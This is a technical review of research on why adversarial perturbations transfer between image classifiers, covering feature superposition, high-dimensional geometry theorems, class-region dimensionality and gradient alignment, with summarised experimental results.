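Networks trained on the same data may have similar decision boundaries because they arrange their internal features in similar ways. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain transfer. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and a perturbation can exploit the overlaps. If two networks overlap their features in the same way, the same perturbation will fool both.

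### Superposition and interference

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of m numbers, called activations. Researchers who study these activations often assume that a feature, such as the presence of a wheel, corresponds to a direction in the m-dimensional space. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the activations are

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

In m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more than m features in those dimensions, along directions that overlap but still let later layers recover each feature approximately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that compress and then reconstruct their inputs. When each feature was present in only 10% of inputs, a network with two dimensions stored five features, arranged as a pentagon.

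To read feature j, a later layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

Interference is the sum of what other features add to the reading of one feature. When five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature makes each neighbour appear 31% active. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, and the network can filter out small errors. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing each change so that its interference pushes the target feature's reading in the intended direction. If K features are spread evenly over m dimensions, this moves the reading √(K/m) times as far as a change of the same total size to the target feature alone. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 2.2.

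Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found the same trend with a different attack, and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. They saw signs of that reduction in ResNet18 image classifiers, but could not change superposition directly in those networks to test whether robustness would change.

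These results concern the vulnerability of single models. Elhage and colleagues suggested in passing that perturbations might transfer if correlations between features largely determine how a network arranges them. Stevinson and colleagues tested this.

### The best perturbation in a linear bottleneck

Their test task has K classes. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. This rule makes it possible to recompute the true label after any perturbation. The network compresses the input x to m numbers, with m smaller than K, and then computes a score for each class c:

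h = Wₑx,  z_c = w_c·h.

The trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

Suppose an attacker wants class b to overtake class a. The gap between their scores is (w_b − w_a)·h. A perturbation r changes h by Wₑr, so it changes the gap by

(w_b − w_a)·Wₑr = r·Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a).

Among all perturbations of one ℓ2 length, this is greatest when r is parallel to the second vector, so the best perturbation is

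r ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a).

This is the same rule as in the two-class linear example, where the best step follows the weight vector. Superposition explains the individual entries. In the trained networks, the evidence for class c moves the activations roughly along w_c, so the attack changes that evidence in proportion to w_c·(w_b − w_a). Changing the evidence for a third class helps the attack if that class's direction overlaps unequally with the other two, even though this evidence doesn't affect whether a or b has more evidence.

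The effect can be seen in an example with three classes, one input number for each class, and two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). The first two rows of the table are models that Stevinson and colleagues compare, and the third reverses the direction of class 3. The attack tries to change the prediction from class 2 to class 1, so the relevant difference is w₁ − w₂ = (1, −1). The last column gives the three class scores for the input (0.2, 1, 0) after adding (0.2, −0.2, 0.28), the most effective perturbation of its length against the second model.

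| Direction of class 3 | Best perturbation is parallel to | Scores after the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1, 0) | 0.6, 1.0, 1.13 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1, 1.41) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 |
| (−1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1, −1.41) | 0.2, 1.0, 0.57 |

All three models label the original input correctly as class 2. The perturbed input is (0.4, 0.8, 0.28), so class 2 is still correct. The second model is on its decision boundary, and a slightly longer step changes its output to class 1. The first model outputs class 3, which is wrong but not the label the attacker wanted. The third model remains correct because, in its arrangement of directions, the added evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 and raises that of class 2. With three perpendicular directions in three dimensions, the scores would equal the evidence, and any perturbation that changed the model's output would also change the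 true label.

Stevinson and colleagues then attacked trained networks with PGD and compared the perturbations with the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about zero. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because PGD would match the formula closely even in a network without superposition. The network is linear, and PGD follows its gradient, which is a weighted mixture of the formula's directions for the different wrong classes. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is a more independent test, and its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the formula for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

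Changing the amount of superposition is more informative. When m equalled K, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With m fixed at 2, raising the number of classes from 2 to 8 reduced accuracy under attack from 98.7% to 11.1%. Part of that drop may come from the task itself, since the two highest totals are often closer together when there are more classes.

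### Rotated representations

Two networks can store the same features along completely different directions and still have identical adversarial perturbations. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and suppose the second network has Wₑ′ = QWₑ and w_c′ = Qw_c for every class. Its best perturbation is parallel to

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_b − Qw_a) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_b − w_a) = Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a),

the same as for the first network. A rotation preserves all the angles between features, and the attack depends only on these angles and the lengths.

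The proposition is true but explains little by itself. The same cancellation applies to the scores, so the two networks give identical outputs for every input, and any perturbation that fools one also fools the other. Equal angles are not necessary for this. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* considers a second network whose activations differ from the first's by any invertible linear map, even one that stretches the space and changes the angles. If the readout weights compensate, the two networks again compute the same function. An explanation of transfer still has to show why separately trained networks come close to computing the same function far from their training data.

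The proposition also applies most naturally to layers without an activation function. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating their linear hidden layer doesn't change what the model computes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so most rotations of a ReLU layer do change what the network computes.

Rotation also helps explain the earlier finding that input perturbations can transfer while activation perturbations generally don't. Each network's encoder converts an input perturbation into that network's own coordinates, but an activation perturbation bypasses the encoder. If a random rotation separates two networks with 512-dimensional activations, the best activation perturbation for one typically has only about 3.5% as much effect on the other, and is as likely to help as to harm. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that activation perturbations do transfer when the two networks'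 activations are already closely aligned, as in models fine-tuned from the same original.

### Correlated data and transfer

Separately trained networks would arrange their features similarly if the data largely determined the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues propose that features that are often active together move to directions where they interfere less. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights under each of three conditions. In the first, the evidence for each class varied independently. In the second, classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together.

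To compare two networks, they calculated the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network, then correlated the two sets of cosines. The table's middle column gives this correlation for six classes in two dimensions.

| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Around the whole ring | 0.92 | 98% |
| Within pairs only | 0.47 | 33% |
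| None | 0.18 | 5% |

Perturbations transfer more often between networks with more similar arrangements of features, as the account predicts. But the experiment changed the arrangements by changing the data, so it doesn't separate their effects. The networks in the last row had the same design, the same labelling rule and training data with the same statistics, and each was easy to fool, yet their perturbations almost never transferred. Shared data therefore don't guarantee shared adversarial directions when all the features play the same role in the data.

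### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score. They compared these changes with a prediction based only on the final-layer weights, w_c·(w_b − w_a) for each class c, where a is the original class and b is the target. They left out a and b, which would match automatically. In the table, "Agreement between networks" is the correlation of class arrangements across networks with different random starting weights.

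| Dimensions per class (m/K) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, match with prediction | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, agreement between networks | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, match with prediction | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, agreement between networks | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

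The attacks matched the prediction best when the bottleneck was tightest. This is partly because every class score is a dot product with the same m activations. With m = 2, a perturbation can change the ten CIFAR-10 scores only by shifting two numbers, so an attack has few ways to move an image from one class to another.

They also trained transformers without a bottleneck and increased the weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the match with the prediction rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A network can therefore create its own bottleneck. But the match was only 0.14 at a weight decay of 0.1, the setting used in the bottleneck experiments, so the packing of classes in the last layer accounted for little of the attack unless the weight decay was unusually strong.

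Removing the bottleneck had made the linear networks robust, but it did not do the same for the image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the tightest bottleneck and 13.8% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. It also shows that overlap between classes in the last layer isn't what makes these networks fragile. The cause might be overlap among features in earlier layers, or something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and that it may matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

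The evidence from images is only indirect evidence about transfer. The networks arranged their classes similarly, for example placing cats near dogs, but Stevinson and colleagues report no transfer rates between them. The similarity also disappeared when they took a transformer pretrained on more than 14 million images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes were about equally spaced in an order that varied randomly between runs. Their explanation is that networks arrange classes similarly when they find the same ones hard to tell apart, and the fine-tuned networks no longer confused any.

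### Deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) show which shared properties go with transfer in practice. They trained 60 networks to distinguish real faces from manipulated ones, combining six backbones (the main network designs), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated images, changing each pixel by up to 8/255, and tested the perturbed images on all the other detectors.

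The perturbations came from two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods, while CW-EOT optimises a perturbation to keep working when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy. Both fooled the source detector on more than 99% of images, but on average AutoAttack fooled a different detector on only 7.2% and CW-EOT on 19.5%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when source and target shared a property, with their other recorded properties held fixed.

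| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All of these properties could make two networks pack their features in similar ways, so the results are compatible with the account of Stevinson and colleagues. The results are equally compatible with other explanations, because Mamede and colleagues did not measure the detectors' representations or gradients. They also trained each configuration only once, so random variation between training runs could affect individual comparisons. A shared backbone mattered most for one attack and shared pretraining for the other. This complicates any account based on packing alone, because each pair of detectors has the same internal arrangements whichever attack is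 used. Different attacks may exploit different similarities between two networks.

Detectors with the same backbone and pretraining start from the same weights, so they may keep some of the same accidental sensitivities. This cannot fully explain the pretraining result for CW-EOT, because only 120 of the 870 matched comparisons involved two detectors with the same backbone. If shared pretraining had no effect in the other 750, its average effect in those 120 would have to be about 154 percentage points, which is impossible. Pretraining on the same task must therefore also increase transfer between detectors with different backbones. For AutoAttack, the corresponding figure is 68 points, so shared starting weights could still explain that result.

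The detectors distinguish only two classes, so their last layers have far more dimensions than classes and can represent the classes without overlap. If superposition explains transfer between these detectors, the overlapping features must be in earlier layers, where they have no labels and are harder to measure.

### Separating packing from the data

The data view and the packing view overlap considerably, since Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data determine how features are arranged. The views differ on what a shared perturbation changes. If the data alone determine the directions, the perturbation must change something that predicts the wrong label in the data, such as a non-robust feature. If packing matters too, the perturbation can also change features unrelated to either label, such as the evidence for class 3 in the three-class example.

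The two views also make different predictions for networks that learn the same data but arrange their features differently. In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST. Normally trained pairs had highly correlated features in a late layer, regardless of how far apart their weights were. When Wiedeman and Wang trained pairs with a penalty on this correlation, transfer fell considerably, though less so for large perturbations, and accuracy hardly changed. Sharing the same data was therefore not enough to preserve the original transfer rate. However, the penalty may have made the networks rely on different predictive features instead of packing the same ones differently, as Wiedeman and Wang suspect.

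Comparisons of existing networks give no consistent answer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 ImageNet networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks' activations relate the same inputs to one another. It found no consistent correlation between this score and transfer. A decision tree predicted the transfer of some attacks accurately, but it also used the number of layers in each network, and those attacks had nearly the same success rate across the networks. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes a correlation hard to detect. CKA may also be the wrong measure, because stretching a network's activations lowers the score even if the readout compensates so that the network computes the same function. In language models, *AnchorRep*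 (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that greater similarity went with more transfer within model families but less transfer between them.

Researchers could test this view directly by training image classifiers on the same data with frozen final-layer weights, giving every network in one group the same class directions and each network in a second group its own random arrangement. If packing in the last layer causes transfer, perturbations should transfer much better within the first group than within the second, especially when the attack targets a particular wrong label. If the data alone determine the directions, the two groups should have similar transfer rates, provided that they are equally accurate. Similar rates would not rule out a role for how earlier layers pack features, and researchers would need to identify that packing before they could control it.

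## The view that class regions fill the input space

A network gives a label to every possible input, including images of pure noise. If the region it assigns to each class comes close to every input, an attacker needs only a small perturbation to reach a wrong label. This explanation began with theorems about high-dimensional spaces, which hold for any classifier. In 2026, researchers measured the class regions of trained networks and found that these regions extend in almost every direction.

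### Concentration of measure

In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any set that covers a substantial fraction of it. For example, if a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is split into two halves, a random point in one half is usually close to the other half, because each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√n in size. An isoperimetric inequality extends this to any set that covers at least half of the sphere, because at least as much of the surface lies within a given distance of such a set as of a half-sphere.

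Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this fact into a theorem about classifiers. It has three assumptions:

- All inputs lie on the sphere, and the classifier gives every point on it a label.
- The classifier assigns class c to at most half of the sphere.
- The density of class c is nowhere more than V times that of a uniform distribution.

Take a random input from class c. With probability at least

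1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels it already or gives a different label to some point within a distance ε along the sphere.

Points with other labels cover at least half of the sphere, so whatever the shape of the decision boundary, at most a share √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface is further than ε from all of them. Inputs of class c are at most V times as common in that area as uniformly random points. With n = 784, V = 2 and ε = 0.1, an input of class c therefore has at least a 97.5% chance of being within ε of a point with another label. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

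Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where such a theorem describes trained networks well. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and the errors were almost as far away as the theorem allows. Another network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

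MNIST leaves much more room for robustness. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate alone does not explain why they were so close.

### A perturbation that fools two classifiers

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the argument to transfer between models. It assumes that a generator g produces each image from a latent vector z, whose d coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

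Suppose that two classifiers, f and h, disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, and that f assigns no class to more than ½ − δ of them. With probability at least

1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)) − 2δ,

a random image has a single perturbation, no longer than η, that changes its label under both classifiers.

The proof starts with an image that both classifiers put in class i. The latent vectors that neither classifier puts in class i make up at least half of the latent distribution, so by the Gaussian version of the isoperimetric inequality, nearly every latent vector is close to one of them. Moving the image's latent vector to that nearby one changes both labels at once. The term 2δ removes the images on which the classifiers already disagree, which the proof counts twice, once under each classifier's label.

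For η = 3L, the guaranteed share is 97% if the classifiers disagree on 1% of images and 79% if they disagree on 10%. Two classifiers that each have a 5% error rate can disagree on at most 10% of images. Under these assumptions, any two accurate classifiers therefore share some adversarial perturbations, however different their designs.

The theorem guarantees only that a shared perturbation exists. An attacker who knows only f may find a different perturbation that leaves h's label unchanged. The same problem arose with overlapping cones of adversarial directions. The guaranteed perturbations can also be long. For CIFAR-10, with a generator of 100 latent dimensions, the single-classifier version of the theorem guarantees that a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation of at most 10% of a typical image's length. The most fragile quarter needed at most about 0.02% for two ordinary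 networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theorem doesn't explain why these perturbations are 50 to 500 times shorter than its bound.

The theorem holds for any classifier, including people. The perturbed image is itself a generated image, and two accurate classifiers may well be right to put it in another class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people withstand small perturbations, a smooth generator with many latent dimensions can't be a correct model of natural images.

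### Photographs occupy almost no volume

The factor V weakens the sphere theorem for real images. If a class occupies only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a sphere in 784 dimensions, V is at least 10¹⁰⁰, and the theorem guarantees nothing for distances below about 0.77. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a classifier can withstand perturbations of length ε on most inputs only if most of the inputs in at least one class fit into a volume of at most C exp(−nε), where C depends on the classifier. Such concentration isn't sufficient for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region, but a robust classifier exists if the regions are also well separated.

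Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how concentrated real classes are. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values in an image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the larger size, n is 27,648 and the box fills about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the space of possible images.

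Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for images, whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, guarantees nothing in this case unless the mean squared change per pixel is above λ/π, or 0.93. The maximum is 1, which requires turning every black pixel white and every white pixel black, with no grays in the image. The volumes are rough, because the researchers had to create most of the 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. But a mean squared change of less than 10⁻³ was enough to fool every network in the study on 90% of images, so the theorem would not cover such attacks even if λ were a hundred times smaller.

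Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image datasets, using four designs, four resolutions and either no defence or one of three defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this change and the corresponding ℓ2 length for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

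| Images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images, classed by generator | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel fell 6- to 23-fold, but the total length increased because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. If the images were spread evenly over the input space, the theorem would guarantee the same ℓ2 length at every resolution, and the change per pixel would fall 39-fold. If the larger images only repeated each pixel, the change per pixel needed to fool the best possible classifier would stay the same. Shafahi and colleagues proved this for enlarged MNIST digits. The measured values lie between these two cases.

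Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design causes adversarial examples, but several results suggest that the input space alone isn't the cause. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by repeating pixels, ordinary networks became much easier to fool, although the best achievable robustness had not changed. They attribute this to weak training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that even convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, so a suitable architecture is enough to produce them without any learning from data.

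The resolution study's CLIP-based classifiers resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels and pass it to the same frozen encoder, so most of the network is identical at every resolution. On the seed images, the required change per pixel still fell about tenfold as resolution increased, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, probably because a 400-by-400 image lets the attacker add fine patterns that a 64-by-64 image can't hold. More input dimensions can therefore help the attacker even when the architecture hardly changes, without the concentration that the theorems assume.

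### Measuring a network's class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, focus on the regions that a network has learned rather than on the data. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as all images to which the network assigns that class with probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that a network is fragile because these regions have far more dimensions than the set of natural images of the class, and so come close to every input.

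Because the strict dimension of such a region is always that of the input space, they estimated an effective dimension instead. They first collected images from each region:

1. Start from an image of uniform random noise.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class, and return any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
3. Repeat the second step until the probability exceeds 0.9.

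They then computed the participation ratio of up to a million such images per class. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the images along the principal directions of their covariance matrix, the participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

For three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/18 = 2. It would be 3 if the variances were equal and 1.04 if they were 100, 1 and 1. The ratio thus measures how many directions the images vary substantially in.

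The second estimate uses the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In d dimensions, the second distance exceeds t times the first with probability t⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio of the two distances is 2 in one dimension but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The number of images needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, and with too few images the method underestimates the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat the results for networks as lower bounds. The estimates for CIFAR-10 networks were still rising at a million images.

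| Network and images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Neighbour estimate, network | Neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 | At least 500 | About 20 |
| CLIP, "cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | At least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 | At least 3,450 | About 45 |
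| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 | Not measured | Not measured |

For CLIP, which has no fixed classes, the region contains every image whose representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption's representation. Regions for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as the region for a string of random letters. Images sampled from these regions look like noise.

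To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the squared difference between two random pixel values is 1/6 on average. The second term is the square of the distance by which the image lies outside the ellipsoid in the other d directions.

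Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For D = 3,072, the formula gives a squared distance of 510 at 10 dimensions, 470 at 250 and only 13 at 3,060. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, they report about 50, while the formula gives 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores the effect of the shortest axes. Even a squared distance of 50 means a perturbation of length 7.1, which is four times the longest allowed under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel. The model shows how distance falls with dimension but does not by itself produce adversarial examples of realistic size.

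### Spread, volume and distance

A region can have a high participation ratio without having a large volume. Three line segments, one along each axis, have a participation ratio of 3 and no volume. Shrinking a region to a tenth of its width leaves the ratio unchanged, but in the ellipsoid model it raises the squared distance for a full-dimensional region from 11 to 428. That is nearly the value for a region of only a few hundred dimensions at the original size. Dimension therefore predicts distance only if the regions have similar widths.

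The class regions also can't all fill the space in the ordinary sense. A network can't give two classes a probability above 0.9 at once, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap and each occupy at most a tenth of the space on average. But any region that fills a tenth of the space, whatever its shape, lies within 1.9 of at least 95% of uniformly random images. This follows from an extension of the concentration argument that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use for targeted attacks. By comparison, two random CIFAR-sized images are about 22.6 apart.

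The theorem doesn't cover photographs, but they also seem to be close to every class. In the resolution study's most robust networks, at 400 by 400 pixels, the perturbations needed to reach a chosen wrong class were on average only about 1.5 to 2 times as long as those needed to reach any wrong class. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their search from natural images and found slightly shorter distances than from noise.

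Another problem is that the search starts from noise, which already varies equally in every direction, and stops as soon as it enters the region. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 measured for the WideResNet. If the region is a short step away, the sampled images are only slightly altered noise and keep the noise's participation ratio. The measured dimension then partly reflects the region's distance from noise, so it can't independently explain that distance. Starting from plain or smoothly varying images would show how much of the result depends on the noise.

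The comparison with natural images is also uneven. The network's region contains every input the network would assign to the class, whereas the dimension given for natural images comes only from photographs in a dataset. People would still recognise a cat if every pixel changed slightly at random, so the set of all images they would call a cat also has full dimension in the strict sense, and it is more spread out than the photographs alone. A fair comparison would measure this larger set.

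### Dimension and robustness across networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the regions had lower participation ratios and were further from random images. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

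In the most robust networks, some samples from the regions with the lowest dimensions looked like real objects. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, samples from regions with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140 were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses. People could not recognise the samples from another network, which had a robust accuracy of 43% and participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. The second network also shows that attacks can fail on many images even when a region spreads in most directions.

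The correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. The networks differ in training method, architecture and training data, and any of these could affect both dimension and robustness. For example, adversarial training could flatten the network's response to small changes, which would make it robust and also force the search to travel further from noise. Testing for causation would require reducing the dimension directly and checking whether robustness improves.

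The fixed threshold may exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60 to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes most real images from a robust network's region and pushes the search toward unusually strong examples of the class. That alone would lengthen the path from noise and make the samples more alike. Setting the threshold at each network's typical confidence on real images would remove this difference.

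In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used another method and found the opposite trend. Networks with higher accuracy and better resistance to corrupted images tended to have class regions of higher dimension. The researchers searched for each class inside random flat subspaces passing through a training image. If a search in d* dimensions usually succeeds, they take the region's dimension to be D − d*, where D is the dimension of the input space, because two flat subspaces generally meet when their dimensions add up to at least D. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every class region had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, so an attacker with no limit on perturbation size could reach any class by combining fewer than 72 random directions.

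The two results can both be true because resistance to ordinary corruption, such as blur or random noise, differs from resistance to an attacker, and the search through random subspaces measures how easy a region is to reach, not how its samples vary. Whether a low-dimensional class region is a sign of a better network therefore depends on which kinds of robustness and dimension one measures.

### From large regions to transfer

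A region that comes close to every input can explain why one model is fragile, but transfer requires a perturbation that moves an input into a wrong region of both models. Large regions make this more likely in one respect, because two flat subspaces that each lack 12 of the 3,072 dimensions usually share at least 3,048 if they meet. Fort and colleagues similarly describe an ensemble, a group of networks that predict together, as an intersection of its members' class regions. If the curved regions of real networks intersect in a similar way, two models should both confidently assign many of the same images to the same wrong class.

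An attacker who knows only the source model still has to find one of these images. For example, in the earlier pair of linear models with perpendicular gradients, each class region fills half of the space, but an attack that follows one model's gradient never fools the other. The participation ratio can't distinguish this pair from two identical classifiers, because rotating a region changes the directions that lead into it but not its participation ratio. The orthogonal count at a single input can't distinguish them either when each model is measured separately.

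The results for robust networks suggest that smaller regions might even produce more transfer. Other accurate networks will probably classify an image from one network's "horse" region as a horse if it looks like one to a person, but they may not if it looks like noise. Salvatore and colleagues' samples would allow a direct test, in which each of the 18 networks classifies the images collected from the other 17. If large regions cause transfer, samples from the least robust networks should be the most likely to get the same label from the other networks.

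## Do attacks transfer because gradients align?

The simplest explanation of transfer is that two models' loss gradients point in similar directions at the same input, so a perturbation that follows the source's gradient also raises the target's loss. But attacks also transfer between networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular. Perturbation length explains much of this apparent conflict, because a long perturbation can transfer even when the gradients are only slightly aligned.

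### Nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For each pair of networks, the average cosine between their gradients at the same photograph was between 0.01 and 0.04, which corresponds to an angle of more than 87 degrees.

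Their attacks transferred anyway. The table gives perturbation size as the root mean square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. For targeted attacks, the last two columns count only images that received the attacker's chosen label.

| Perturbation | Size | Success on source | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6 | None used | 14–33% |
| One step along the gradient | About 23.5 | 95–99% | 75–93% |
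| Optimised, large | About 23 | 100% | 61–95% |
| Optimised, small | 1.2–1.6 | 100% | 0–16% |
| Optimised, targeted | About 23 | 100% | 0–4% |

Liu and colleagues also mapped the labels that each network gives across a plane in the input space around one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random perpendicular direction. The outlines of the regions where the five networks labelled the image correctly closely matched. Only VGG-16's region had a small hole in it.

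The hole may explain how networks can have matching boundaries but perpendicular gradients. A small perturbation that ends in the hole fools only VGG-16, while a larger one can reach the outer boundary, which lies in nearly the same place for every network. The gradient at the photograph gives only the slope at that point, which may be a poor guide to the outer boundary. However, this evidence comes from a two-dimensional slice of a 150,528-dimensional space, around a single image.

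### Where alignment predicts transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a reason to expect the cosine to matter. Let gₛ and gₜ be the source's and target's loss gradients at an input. If the source's loss is linear, the best perturbation of ℓ2 length ε is r = εgₛ/‖gₛ‖, which raises the target's loss by about

r·gₜ = εc‖gₜ‖,

where c is the gradient alignment. An attacker who knew the target would follow gₜ instead and raise its loss by ε‖gₜ‖. The transferred attack therefore achieves a fraction c of the increase that a direct attack would achieve.

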